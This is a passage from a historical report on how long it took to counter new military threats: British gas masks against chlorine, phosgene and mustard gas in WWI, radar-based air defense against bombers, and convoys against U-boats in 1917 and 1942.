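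The Germans first used phosgene against the British on 19 December 1915, near Ypres. Historians disagree about how well the British hoods protected against it. Jones and 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, say that an improved model, the P helmet, reached the troops in time. The Western Front Association's *The First Phosgene Attack on British Troops* holds that nobody had treated the helmets against phosgene. The disagreement may be partly about the chemicals in the helmets. From January 1916 the army dipped all its helmets in a stronger mixture containing hexamine, according to Royal Irish's *16th (Irish) Division Gassed, Battle of Hulluch*, a regimental history page, so the December helmets lacked the ingredient meant specifically for phosgene. They probably still gave some protection. Two army doctors, F. R. Elliott and C. G. Douglas, studied five German cloud attacks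 between December 1915 and August 1916, and the December attack killed the smallest share of its gas casualties, 10.8%.

The Germans then made their clouds denser, and strong concentrations got through the cloth. In the attack of 8 August 1916, 46% of the British gas casualties died. Elliott and Douglas attributed this to crowding, because one set of troops was relieving another. Crowding better explains the number of casualties than the high share who died, so the strength of the gas probably mattered too.

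Soldiers could not adapt a soaked hood to each new gas, but a mask with its chemicals in a separate box could take a new filling. Edward Harrison, a pharmaceutical chemist who had joined the infantry, began work on such a mask in July 1915, at first using a converted army water bottle as the box. Soda lime and permanganate granules would absorb a wide range of gases, but they crumbled into a dust that choked the wearer, and hardening them made them useless. Harrison found a formula that worked after forty-nine attempts. Between February and June 1916 the army issued 200,000 Large Box Respirators to gunners and machine gunners. General issue of a compact version, the Small Box Respirator, began that August or in the autumn, and Jones says every man at the front had one within five months. Germany had introduced a mask with a canister early in 1916. According to 1914-1918-online, it used activated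 charcoal, which traps gas on its surface.

By 1917 the mask was no longer something people could make at home. When the United States entered the war that year, the first American copy of the Small Box Respirator failed British tests, and the American army ordered 600,000 masks from Britain, according to 1914-1918-online's *Science and Technology USA*.

### How many men the masks saved

Elliott and Douglas compared casualties with the number of troops involved in three attacks, one in December 1915 and two in late April 1916, when the British had hoods. Their figures allow a rough comparison with Joy's estimates for the first attack, on 22 April 1915.

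| | Ypres, 22 April 1915, no masks | Three attacks, December 1915 and April 1916, cloth hoods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of troops who became gas casualties | 22–25% | 4.1% |
| Share of troops who died of gas | about 5% | about 0.7% |
| Share of gas casualties who died | 21–24% | 19% |

Far fewer of the troops became casualties once they had hoods, even though the later clouds contained phosgene as well as chlorine. The share of casualties who died (last row) barely changed. The comparison may overstate the hoods' effect, since the doctors' count of troops involved could include men well back from the front line.

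The box respirator's effect is harder to judge from casualties, because the Germans sent no more gas clouds against the British after August 1916. Gas shells were replacing cylinders, but the Germans kept using clouds against the French for almost another year. In the last of these attacks, at Seicheprey on 1 July 1917, 136 of 450 French gas casualties died. The French still relied heavily on the M2, a mask of impregnated cloth, and Fitzgerald calls French masks notoriously unreliable. This suggests the box respirator was one reason the Germans stopped using clouds against the British.

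Chlorine's advantage lasted days if measured to the first counter, or about twenty months if measured to the winter of 1916–17, when British troops could withstand the strongest chlorine and phosgene clouds. Surprise could still briefly restore the attacker's advantage. Livens projectors, first used by the British in 1917, fired up to 800 drums of gas at once, which either caught the Germans without their masks on or overwhelmed the filters. The Germans copied the projector and used it against the Italians at Caporetto in October 1917.

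### Forcing the mask off

In July 1917 the Germans tried to make soldiers remove their masks by firing Blue Cross shells. These contained diphenyl chloroarsine, an arsenic compound meant to pass through the filters as a fine dust and cause uncontrollable sneezing. A soldier who tore off his mask would breathe the lethal diphosgene that the Germans fired alongside these shells.

Blue Cross shells failed against British filters for two reasons. German designers had put the chemical in a glass bottle inside a high-explosive shell, and the burst rarely made particles fine enough to get through them. The British had also used the same idea with another chemical, and between April and June 1917 they had issued an extra particle filter to protect their own troops around Ypres. They had the counter before the Germans fired the first shell, so the Germans had almost no period of advantage. German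 gunners later found a better use for Blue Cross. Because it sounded like ordinary high explosive, they fired it first, to start men sneezing before they could get their masks on.

### Mustard gas

On the night of 12–13 July 1917, two days after the first Blue Cross bombardment, the Germans fired about 50,000 shells of another new agent, mustard gas, into Ypres. Mustard gas is an oily liquid that blisters skin and injures eyes and lungs, and it evaporates so slowly that ground stays dangerous for hours or days. Men who breathed it or sat on it usually felt little at first, and many had no reason to put on a mask. The British admitted 2,143 cases, of whom 95 died. Within three weeks they had admitted about 14,000, more than their casualties from gas shells in the whole previous year.

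Scientists took three days to identify mustard gas, by examining unexploded shells. The British had tested it on cats in 1916 but rejected it because it did not kill enough of them. They did not notice how long the gas lingered, so they prepared no defense.

Many early victims of mustard gas had used their masks, which could not protect the skin. Stack, Coombs and Rolfe (1920), in *Poisoning by "Mustard" Gas*, described 67 patients they saw in July 1917, and 53 of them had used gas helmets, according to the extract in *Wisdom from the past*, a journal's reprint of its old papers. But when Douglas questioned 384 British mustard casualties in March 1918, over 43% said they had not worn a mask at all after the bombardment, when the liquid was still evaporating. Blistering was rare among them. Wearing a mask for long enough would have spared many of these men.

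Protecting the skin from mustard gas required clothing and washing. The French issued oil-soaked fatigue uniforms and treated gloves and boots, but the British found that the gloves and boots let mustard through. British advisers at first thought the injuries did not justify special clothing, and when the army issued some in March 1918, it was seldom available when needed. According to Fitzgerald's table, first aid had to remove the liquid from the skin within three minutes. Troops spread chloride of lime on contaminated ground, but often had too little to cover it. In September and October 1918, mustard still caused 3,000 to 4,000 British casualties a week. Losses eased only as German supplies and organization broke down and Allied troops got better at crossing contaminated ground. Defenders still had no adequate counter at the armistice, so the delay was at least sixteen months.

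The window would look much smaller if it were defined by deaths. Mustard caused 160,526 recorded British gas casualties, 88% of the total, but only 2.5% of these men died, compared with about a tenth of those injured by other gases. British records omit soldiers whom chlorine killed on the field in the first attacks. Totals for all armies are much less certain. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* lists about 1.3 million casualties and 91,000 deaths, 56,000 of them Russian, while Jones estimates half a million casualties and 18,000 deaths.

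### What the mask cost its wearer

The hoods of 1915 and 1916 were stiflingly hot, and anyone who wore one for long rebreathed some of his own carbon dioxide. The Small Box Respirator had a nose clip and a mouthpiece held between the teeth. Joy quotes a British officer who wrote, "The mask makes you feel only half a man."

Besides being uncomfortable, masks kept many soldiers from doing their jobs. The medical note of 1916 reports that English officers who removed their masks to give orders suffocated almost at once. In Douglas's 1918 sample, over 44% had taken their masks off at intervals during the bombardment. A telephonist had removed his to speak, gunners had lowered theirs to correct their sights, and a medical officer had taken his off to treat the wounded.

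Once the box respirator made gas shells less likely to kill, German gunners used them to keep men masked for hours and so less able to fight. On the night of 20–21 July 1917, a two-hour bombardment with Green Cross (lethal lung agents) and Blue Cross shells completely silenced the British batteries at Voormezele. Mustard gas does not appear in accounts of the attack.

British gas instructions, which Auld quotes, treated gas casualties as preventable if soldiers were vigilant and well drilled. That was largely true of the lung gases after 1916. By then the mask was an effective counter as measured by deaths, but not by the fire a battery could keep up, because gunners might survive and still have to stop firing. Masks also hampered attackers. German infantry who advanced in them behind their own gas in the summer of 1918 found it exhausting.

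## Threats foreseen in peacetime: the bomber and radar-based air defense

Unlike a gas mask, which protected its wearer whatever his neighbors did, a defense against bombers worked only if observers, telephone operators, gunners and pilots passed information to one another faster than the bombers flew. Britain built such a defense in 1917 and 1918, while bombs were falling on London, and again in the late 1930s, before the next war began.

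### London, 1917 and 1918

On 25 May 1917, a force of 23 German airplanes set out on their first raid on London but bombed the coastal town of Folkestone, which had no warning. The British army had recently run down its home defenses because it thought it had beaten the Zeppelin airships and wanted the gun crews in France. Haines (2020), an archivist at the Royal Air Force Museum, quotes an order that forbade most anti-aircraft gunners to fire at aircraft by day or night.

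On 13 June, 17 of the new bombers, called Gothas, reached London in daylight. They killed 162 people and injured 432, more than any other bombing attack on England in that war. According to H. A. Jones's British official history, *The War in the Air*, 92 pilots took off to meet them. Each flew alone, and most never saw a German aircraft. The German leader reported that all his aircraft landed safely.

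The cabinet agreed to expand the flying corps from 108 squadrons to 200, but that could not help London that summer. Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the army in France, advised that Britain could not supply enough aircraft and pilots for patrols to catch the bombers except by luck. He agreed to try patrols with two of his squadrons for a fortnight. On 4 July, about 18 bombers attacked Harwich and Felixstowe, and none of the 83 pilots who went up from Essex found them. One of Haig's squadrons was waiting at Calais, near the bombers' route home, but confused communications kept it on the ground until it was too late. The two squadrons returned to the front on 5 and 6 July, and on 7 July, 22 bombers flew over London.

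Lack of information hampered the pilots more than lack of aircraft. The government put London's defenses under one officer, Edward Ashmore, and Historic England's *First World War* dates the resulting London Air Defence Area to 31 July 1917. Observers telephoned their reports to a control center at Horse Guards, where staff plotted them on a map and alerted guns, searchlights and fighters. The Weapons and Warfare blog article *Gothas Over London* describes women pushing counters across a huge map table by September 1917, though the table may have taken that form only in mid-1918.

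Daylight raids ended in August 1917, after the defenders destroyed three Gothas during an attack on Ramsgate and Dover. The Germans returned by night in September. London Museum's *The First World War air raids on London* reports that perhaps 300,000 people were sheltering in the Underground every night by the end of that month. Ashmore hung curtains of wire from balloons, and his guns fired barrages in the bombers' path. The shells were less effective than the gunners believed, and some fell on London. On 28 September the defenders destroyed three Gothas, and six more crashed on landing. In the last and largest airplane raid, on the night of 19 May 1918, the defenders brought down seven bombers, and the Germans called off the campaign.

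Defenders took three months from the Folkestone raid to answer day raids and a year to answer night raids. The figure for night raids may overstate the defense's success, since landing accidents also wore down the bomber force.

### Speed and warning

Greater speed alone could let a bomber get past Ashmore's defenses. Suppose a city lies 50 miles inland, observers first report a bomber as it crosses the coast, and a fighter needs 15 minutes from the order to reach the bomber's height. At 80 miles an hour, roughly a Gotha's speed, the bomber takes 37 minutes to reach the city, so the fighter is in position 22 minutes before it arrives. At 240 miles an hour, which some bombers reached in the 1930s, the bomber arrives in 12.5 minutes, while the fighter is still climbing.

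The higher an aircraft flew, the harder it was to track by sound. Engine noise from 20,000 feet takes about 19 seconds to reach the ground, and in that time a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour covers more than a mile. A searchlight pointed at the sound would therefore miss the bomber.

### Baldwin's argument

Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the cabinet, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "The bomber will always get through." *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932) argues that enemy aircraft could bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war. They would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector that the defenders had to search would hold between ten and hundreds of cubic miles of air, which cloud or fog might fill. Baldwin held that no country could put up enough fighters to have much chance of meeting a bomber there,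 and so "The only defence is in offence".

He called this a matter of mathematical calculation but did not give one. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a bomber takes two minutes to cross a sector of 100 cubic miles, five miles square and four high. A fighter flying at 180 miles an hour, whose pilot can see half a mile in every direction, searches about 4.7 cubic miles in that time, so he has roughly a 5% chance of seeing the bomber. The defenders need 15 such fighters for an even chance. If cloud cuts the pilot's view to 100 yards, they need more than 1,100 in that sector alone, and the bomber could fly through a different one.

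Baldwin assumed in his calculation, without saying so, that pilots have to find the bombers themselves. If someone on the ground can tell a pilot where to fly, the size of the sky hardly matters. Radar made that assumption false, but the rest of his argument still held because bombers were still fast and clouds were still thick. Many people in the early 1930s also feared that bombers could outrun fighters, and for a few years some could. Baldwin did not use that argument, and aircraft designers answered it with faster fighters rather than radar.

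Few people at the time challenged the assumption. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), a history blog post, describes a later debate in which Baldwin cited his own sentence to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition cited it to argue that an air arms race was futile. H. A. Jones, whose history covered the defeat of the Gothas, also concluded that the only effective defense in the air was offense.

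### From Daventry to the operations room

Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, led a committee that looked for scientific help with air defense. On 26 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver near a BBC short-wave transmitter at Daventry, in central England. When a bomber flew past, the receiver picked up radio waves reflected by its metal frame. The test showed that an aircraft returned a usable echo, but the apparatus could not yet measure the aircraft's position.

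Engineers measured distance by sending out radio energy in short pulses and timing the echo. A pulse travels to an aircraft 100 miles away and back in just over a thousandth of a second. From 1938 the air force used this method in Chain Home, a line of coastal stations that could detect aircraft about 100 miles out. A bomber flying at 240 miles an hour toward the city 50 miles inland now had to cover 150 miles after the first report. That took 37 minutes, as long as the Gotha had needed from the coast, so radar restored the warning time lost to faster bombers.

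The stations generally measured distance to within a mile, but their bearings could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees, an error of nearly 13 miles to one side at a range of 60 miles. Staff in a "filter room" at Fighter Command's headquarters therefore compared reports from neighboring stations. When two stations had measured their distance from the same aircraft, the staff could draw an arc for each on a map and locate the aircraft where the arcs crossed.

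Controllers then had to turn a bomber's position on a map into an order to a pilot. The air force developed a method in trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, from the summer of 1936 to early 1937, before it had the coastal radar chain. The method used simple geometry and is associated with Tizard. Controllers drew a line from the fighter to the bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle on the same side. At equal speeds the two aircraft fly the equal sides of an isosceles triangle and meet at its tip. If the bomber starts 30 miles away and the angle is 40 degrees, each flies 19.6 miles, which takes just under five minutes at 240 miles an hour. A faster fighter reaches the meeting point before the bomber. When the bomber turns, the controller measures the angle again and radios a new heading.

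The method fails if the position is out of date. If a plot takes four minutes to reach the controller, a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour has moved 16 miles. Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command from 1936, therefore relied on a dedicated telephone network to carry reports quickly. In 1940 a coastal station telephoned the filter room, which passed a single cleaned-up track to operations rooms across the country. Each regional group chose which squadrons to send, and a controller at a local sector station guided them by radio until they saw the enemy. Chain Home faced the sea, so the Observer Corps, volunteers whom Ashmore had organized in 1925, followed the raiders by eye and ear once they crossed the coast. Some fighters carried equipment that sent out a regular radio tone, and ground stations took bearings on it to keep track of the fighters.

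The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* calls the decision to put Fighter Command ahead of matching enemy bombers "a colossal shift". The change of priority was large, but the air force already had the observers and an air defense command dating from 1925. Radar gave earlier and better reports to an organization that already knew how to use them.

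### Waiting on the ground

Early warning let fighters wait on the ground. Without it, a defender has to keep them in the air wherever a raid might come. Suppose ten stretches of coast each need 12 fighters overhead through 15 hours of daylight, and a fighter can patrol for 90 minutes per sortie. That takes 1,200 sorties a day, or 300 aircraft flying four sorties each, and a raid still meets only 12 fighters. With 20 or 30 minutes' warning, all 300 can stay on their airfields with full tanks, and a controller can send 60 from nearby fields to meet the raid.

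Coastal shipping was harder to defend because the warning was shorter. Sholto Douglas, who replaced Dowding in November 1940, explains in his official dispatch, *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948), that ships moved along the edge of the system and that controllers could seldom be sure of catching their attackers in time. Squadrons therefore had to fly standing patrols, which Douglas considered wasteful, or sit on forward airfields at an advanced state of readiness.

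In the daylight battle of July to October 1940, the Germans lost roughly 1,700 aircraft and Fighter Command about 900 fighters. Bombers did get through, and London burned, but the Germans could not sustain daylight raids on that scale. British losses were heavy too, and Douglas counts 52 operational day squadrons at the start of November, of which only 26 were first-line squadrons in the strict sense.

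### The same system at night

The Germans turned to heavy night bombing in September 1940 and raided London every night but one for eight weeks. The defenders claimed to have shot down only 79 night bombers in September and October, which Douglas puts at about 0.5% of German night sorties. A crew facing that risk on each raid would have an 86% chance of surviving 30 raids.

On the night of 14 November, about 450 bombers attacked Coventry and killed some 554 people. ibiblio's *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, a chapter of the British official history, counts 125 fighter sorties that night. Their crews saw seven enemy aircraft, and two fighters opened fire but shot none down. The proportions resemble those of June 1917, although the air force now had radar, fast fighters and the best reporting network in the world.

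By day the system only had to bring a squadron within a few miles of a formation, because pilots could see it from there. On a dark night a pilot might not see a bomber until he was a few hundred yards away. The Observer Corps was accurate enough for day fighting but could not guide a pilot that close. Searchlight crews still aimed by sound, as in the First World War, and Douglas reports that the lights were of little use once the Germans flew above 12,000 feet.

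Engineers had been working on and off since 1936 on a radar set small enough for a fighter. Its pulses spread in nearly all directions, and the echo from the ground drowned out any aircraft farther away than the fighter's own height. A fighter at 15,000 feet could therefore detect nothing beyond about 2.8 miles, and the set could not detect aircraft beyond 3.5 miles at any height. Someone on the ground had to guide the fighter that close, at about the right height, which Chain Home could not do over land.

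Night defense still lacked the radar needed for ground-controlled interception, which had to cover inland areas and show both bomber and fighter on one screen. The first mobile station was in place at Sopley, in southern England, by 1 January 1941, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1941*. Night fighters achieved almost nothing until these stations came into general use in March. NZETC's *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force* reports 12,270 German sorties over Britain from November to February and 13 aircraft claimed by Fighter Command, about one for every 940 sorties.

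In the meantime the defenders improvised. They sent bombers to patrol over Birmingham in layers, but the aircraft were too slow to catch the raiders. On 11 January they released 1,252 balloons carrying explosive charges in front of about 60 German bombers, which flew through them unharmed. Interfering with the German radio beams helped as much as any weapon that winter.

HyperWar Foundation's *Analysis of British Night-Fighter Effort*, an appendix to the official history, shows how the twin-engined fighters with radar improved. The percentages in the last column are calculated from its figures.

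| 1941 | Sorties | Radar detections | Combats after a radar detection | Share of detections that led to combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 84 | 44 | 2 | 5% |
| February | 147 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| March | 270 | 95 | 21 | 22% |
| April | 342 | 117 | 50 | 43% |
| May | 643 | 204 | 74 | 36% |

From March to May, about a third of sorties produced a detection, and that share hardly changed. Crews became better at closing the last two or three miles to the target. This fits Douglas's view that success depended less on the defects of the sets than on the skill of ground controllers and radar operators, who were in very short supply. The faster, better-armed Beaufighter was also replacing the Blenheim in the same months, so training was not the only cause.

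British claims overstated German losses. On the night of 10 May 1941 the Germans flew more than 500 sorties against London, and the defenders claimed 28 aircraft, or about 5%. The official history on ibiblio puts the true loss at eight, or 1.6%. The bombers then left for the invasion of Russia. Douglas remained confident that he would soon have made such raids impossible, but the official history judges the night battle a draw at best and possibly a German victory. Later raids in 1941 were small. The defenders claimed seven of fewer than 100 aircraft over the Medway towns in June and six of about 50 over Merseyside in November. If they exaggerated as much as in May, the true rates were between 2% and 3.5%, still several times the rate of the previous autumn.

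### 1917, 1932 or 1940

One window closed in 1918, and faster aircraft later threatened to open another. Treating the years from 1917 to the daylight victory of 1940 as a single 23-year window is less accurate, because no enemy bombed Britain between the wars, so for most of that time there was no loss rate to bring down.

Counting from Baldwin's speech in 1932 to 1940 gives eight years, but the speech was a forecast, not an attack, so the count shows how long the government had to prepare. The Daventry test came more than two years after the speech, partly because a minister who believes defense is impossible has little reason to pay for it.

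Under this report's definition, the British window can open only in 1940, when modern bombers first did measurable harm there. If work began at Daventry and the daytime system was ready when war broke out in September 1939, the lag was four years and seven months. The head start, from Daventry to the first big raids in July 1940, was five years and five months. The daytime system was therefore ready ten months before those raids, and the daytime window was zero. If the Germans had been able to mount the same attack during the Munich crisis of September 1938, the head start would have been a year shorter than the lag, leaving Britain to face a year of raids without a finished system.

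At night the head start was about four years and the lag about five. The window lasted at least eight months, from September 1940 to May 1941, but its full length is unknown because the attackers left. Measured by war production instead of bombers shot down, there was barely a window. The Coventry raid damaged 21 important factories, but half the staff of one large car plant were back at work two days later, and eight months of bombing never stopped British industry.

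Baldwin had spoken in 1932 of "the years that are required to make preparations". The daytime defense consisted largely of things that take years to prepare, such as radar stations, telephone lines and trained controllers, and work on them could begin without knowing when an attack would come. The air force had also foreseen that the Germans would switch to night bombing if they lost too many aircraft by day. Before the war it hoped that searchlights and day fighters would be enough against night raids, and it spent its limited money on the day fighters.

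## Counters known but not used: submarines and convoys

Britain had to invent much of its radar-based air defense, but the best counter to the submarine, the convoy, was centuries old. A convoy is a group of merchant ships that sails together under armed escort, and in 1513 an English bishop was asking for escorts for boats to Calais. Yet the adoption lag lasted months in 1917 and again in 1942, when naval staffs who knew the method let ships sail alone and German submarines, called U-boats, sank them.

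### Why ships are safer in a group

A submarine has to find a ship, get within range and hit it. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy study of the Second World War, estimates how a convoy changes the submarine's chances at each step.

Convoys make it much harder for a submarine to find a target. Submarines often spot ships by their smoke, and at least one ship in a large convoy is nearly always smoking, so a convoy can be seen from farther away. In the analysts' example, the average sighting range is 6 miles for a lone ship and 23 miles for a 64-ship convoy. That is about four times as far, but the submarine has one group to find instead of 64 ships, so it makes only about a sixteenth as many contacts. In general, the range grows roughly with the cube root of the number of ships, *n*, and contacts fall by a factor of *n* to the power 2/3, which is about ten for a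 convoy of 30.

A submarine that does find the convoy meets escorts, which the analysts thought would halve its chance of reaching a firing position. From there it does better than against a lone ship, because a torpedo that misses one target may hit another, and it sinks about twice as many ships per salvo. Multiplying these effects gives

1/10 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/10,

so a ship in a 30-ship convoy runs about a tenth of the risk of a ship sailing alone.

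The recorded difference was smaller than theory predicted. In early 1942, in the part of the Atlantic under American command, losses ran at 4% a month for ships in convoy and 20% for ships sailing alone. The analysts attributed the gap between theory and record to wolf packs, groups of U-boats that called one another to a convoy by radio. If each contact brought two U-boats instead of one, the convoy's advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold.

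First World War figures also suggest that convoys were safer. In British home waters in 1917 and 1918, U-boats sank 257 of the 83,958 ships that sailed under convoy escort, or 0.3%, and 1,500 ships that sailed independently. These totals don't give a loss rate for independent ships because they omit the independent voyages that ended safely. Waters (2023), a historian on the British naval staff, writes in the essays *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* that the independent loss rate was seldom less than twice the convoy rate and often ten to twenty times as high.

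The comparison also depends on which ships count as being in convoy. Early in the Second World War, a ship bound for Gibraltar sank after its escort had turned back as planned, and the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, recorded a convoy loss. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge, objected that the ship had no escort and had the statistics changed. Waters says the government's chief scientific adviser later restored the old method, which made convoys look more dangerous than they were and sailing alone look safer.

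### Blackett and the size of a convoy

Many British officers thought small convoys were safer than large ones. The Admiralty's rule of thumb gave each convoy three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, and nobody seemed to know where the rule came from. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who led the navy's operational research (the scientific study of military operations), noticed that the rule contradicted the officers' belief. In his example, reproduced in Weapons and Warfare, three convoys of 20 ships get five escorts each, while one convoy of 60 gets nine. If the three convoys merged and kept all their escorts, the combined convoy would have fifteen.

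Escorts guard the edge of a convoy, which grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it. Suppose 20 ships fill a circle one mile in radius, and five escorts patrol two miles outside it. Their circuit is 18.8 miles long, so each escort has 3.8 miles to watch. Sixty ships at the same spacing need three times the area, which increases the radius to 1.73 miles and the circuit to 23.4 miles. Fifteen escorts would then have 1.6 miles each, and even the nine that the rule allowed would have 2.6 miles each. The American analysts estimated from attacks in 1941 and 1942 that one escort could effectively screen about two miles, so fifteen escorts could close the larger circuit, while five could cover about half of the smaller one.

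According to a Naval Submarine League review of a book about him, Blackett first found in the loss records that the number of ships sunk per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size, and another analyst supplied the reasoning about the perimeter afterward. The American analysts found the same pattern in 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column below is calculated from the middle of each size range.

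| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

Convoys in all three groups had about the same number of escorts, so the large convoys did better without a denser screen. A U-boat that got through sank about one ship, whether the convoy had 20 ships or 60. This holds only for short-range torpedoes. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can cross three or four columns of ships, so columns beyond that do not give it more chances to hit. A longer-range torpedo would sink more ships in a broader convoy.

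Blackett's group reached its result early in 1943, more than three years into the war. Waters thinks the group could have reached it a year earlier, within hours, from 1918 records stored in the basement of its own building. In those records, Atlantic convoys averaged 15 ships and Mediterranean convoys 7.5, and the Mediterranean convoys lost ships at exactly twice the rate. This would have been a strong clue but hardly proof, because the two seas also differed in their routes and dangers, and U-boats in 1918 attacked one at a time.

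### The delay of 1917

On 1 February 1917 Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats sank merchant ships without warning. Losses were already alarming, and they peaked in April, when the Allies lost 226 ships of more than 500 tons.

British leaders had discussed convoys three months before the campaign began. *Naval Operations*, the official history (Newbolt, 1931), describes a meeting on 2 November 1916 at which David Lloyd George, soon to be prime minister, suggested that three warships might convoy a dozen merchant ships. Admiral John Jellicoe, about to become First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, replied that merchant ships would never keep close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them. Another minister objected that every ship would have to travel at the speed of the slowest.

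An Admiralty pamphlet of January 1917 advised ships to sail singly, because a larger convoy would give a submarine a better chance of a successful attack and be harder to escort. This reasoning covers only what happens once a submarine has found its target. It leaves out how rarely a submarine would find a convoy. In the American estimate, that rarity accounts for the whole tenfold gain, because the other two effects cancel out.

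Merchant captains shared the navy's doubts. When Jellicoe consulted a group of them, they told him unanimously that they could not keep station in a formation, because the navy had taken their best officers and their engine rooms could not make small changes in speed. They preferred to sail alone, or at most in pairs. The Admiralty also expected convoys to crowd the ports and attract mines. The United States, where many convoys would have to assemble, was still neutral and might refuse the use of its harbors.

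Maurice Hankey, secretary to the War Cabinet, answered most of these points in a paper that Lloyd George had read to the admirals on 13 February. He argued that ports already closed so often, and ships took such roundabout routes, that a convoy would waste little extra time. Officials could group ships by speed and leave out the fastest. Merchant seamen could learn to keep station, since the army had taught harder skills to less promising men. He added that the navy always used convoys for its main fleet and for troopships. The admirals accepted his principles but did not see where the escorts would come from, and the War Cabinet did not take up the subject again for a month.

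Destroyers, small fast warships, were scarce. About 279 were in home waters, and most guarded the battle fleet or the Channel. Jellicoe thought he could spare about 20 for the outer approaches, enough to escort incoming ships on one or two Atlantic routes. He believed that protecting only one section of trade would not reduce losses much.

Part of the escort shortage was a counting error. To discourage the enemy, the Admiralty published weekly shipping figures that included every call by every coaster and short-sea trader of 300 tons or more, about 2,500 voyages a week in each direction. Its own staff used these figures to judge how many escorts a convoy system would need. Commander R. G. Henderson, working with the Ministry of Shipping, found that ocean-going ships made only 120 to 140 arrivals and departures a week. With 20 ships to a convoy, that meant six or seven convoys a week each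 way, instead of the 125 implied by the published figure. A full system was now estimated to need 70 or more destroyers. The navy could supply 20 to 30 immediately, and since the system would take months to set up, it had time to look for the other 40.

Evidence from smaller trades arrived at about the same time. Since February, ships carrying coal to northern France had sailed in rough convoys called "controlled sailings", and their losses had fallen sharply. Waters thinks the name misled even the Admiralty about what these sailings were. A trial on the Scandinavian route in April started less well, with two ships torpedoed in separate convoys. Jellicoe cited those losses on 23 April, when he told the War Cabinet that convoys were still under consideration.

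On 1 May the Admiralty cabled its representatives in Washington that it had adopted a comprehensive convoy scheme in principle, and asked the United States, which had entered the war on 6 April, for escorts. It estimated that the New York convoys would need 14 ocean escorts (US Naval History and Heritage Command, 1917). The first ocean convoy sailed in May and regular transatlantic convoys began in June. In August, according to *British Admiralty to Vice Admiral Sir Lewis Bayly, Commander, Southern Ireland*, the Admiralty expected that soon only about two ships a day would arrive alone from the Atlantic, and was preparing to convoy outward-bound ships too. Worldwide losses were down to 87 ships in September, although the number of U-boats at sea kept rising until the end of the year. By November, 90% of ocean-going ships sailed in convoy.

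Historians disagree about who ended the delay. Waters says that Lloyd George forced convoys on the Admiralty, which introduced them slowly and resentfully. Newbolt says that Jellicoe withheld judgment until he had the facts and was close to a decision on 23 April. The new statistics and the American declaration of war both came in the weeks before the decision, which supports Newbolt on the timing. Neither account explains why nobody had checked the count of voyages during the previous winter.

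Six months passed between the meeting of November 1916 and the decision to adopt convoys, and another six before most ocean ships sailed in them. Nobody had to invent anything during that year. A shortage of destroyers and the work of organizing ports and crews explain much of the second six months. For most of the first six, the Admiralty did not know how many destroyers it needed, so the shortage cannot by itself explain why it rejected convoys.

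Many officers also considered convoys passive and preferred to hunt submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Capros not convoy counterattack and destroy* (1956) still argued against this view decades later. Waters compared results from the Second World War and found that aircraft escorting convoys sank more U-boats per hour flown, and per aircraft lost, than those sent out to hunt. U-boats had to approach the escorts to attack a convoy, while hunters had to search the ocean for them.

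### The American coast in 1942

In January 1942, a few weeks after Germany and the United States went to war, U-boats began sinking ships off the American east coast. The British had warned of a heavy concentration of U-boats between New York and Cape Race, Newfoundland, according to Legion Magazine, a Canadian publication. Canada's navy had run convoys and routed shipping since 1939. The US Navy also knew the method, as its destroyers had escorted convoys between Halifax and Iceland since September 1941. Along the American coast, however, merchant ships sailed alone.

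Germany usually had only about six U-boats on station. In sixteen days they sank 13 ships, and tankers made up 70% of the tonnage, according to another article from the Naval Submarine League. In May they sank 41 ships in the Gulf of Mexico. Losses fell along the east coast once the navy organized convoys there, and then in the Caribbean when it extended them. According to a 2023 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, American and Allied leaders took the first seven months of 1942 to learn such lessons.

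One explanation for the delay is that the navy had almost no escort vessels. According to Weapons and Warfare, Admiral Adolphus Andrews, who commanded the Eastern Sea Frontier, began with a small fleet that included seven Coast Guard cutters, three unreliable patrol boats and four wooden submarine chasers, the last two types left over from the First World War. Grouping ships would have made them harder to find even without escorts. But a U-boat that found an undefended group could have stayed with it and fired until it ran out of torpedoes, so the shortage was a serious reason to hesitate.

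Eliot Cohen and John Gooch put more weight on the navy's organization. As Doughty explains in *A Review Essay on Military Misfortunes*, their book *Military Misfortunes* (1990) treats the American campaign as one of five case studies of military failure. They class it as a failure to learn. Sloan (2019) quotes their view that the British did well largely because they could efficiently collect and pass on intelligence and develop suitable doctrine, or agreed methods of fighting. An American officer could read about those methods, but the navy had no single body to turn them into orders. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* supports this, reporting that several services acted against the U-boats from January 1942 without enough coordination. In May 1943 Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, created the Tenth Fleet, a headquarters with no ships, to run the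 whole effort.

The coastal blackout is the best evidence that equipment was not the whole problem. It needed no escorts, yet the authorities ordered it only in April and May 1942, after months in which shore lights could silhouette ships for U-boats attacking at night. The lack of a central headquarters cannot have been decisive either, because convoys had cut losses along the coast well before the Tenth Fleet existed. NDU Press credits the recovery to industrial mobilization and the adoption of proven convoy methods, and says that military leaders had blamed equipment shortages for failures of operations and organization.

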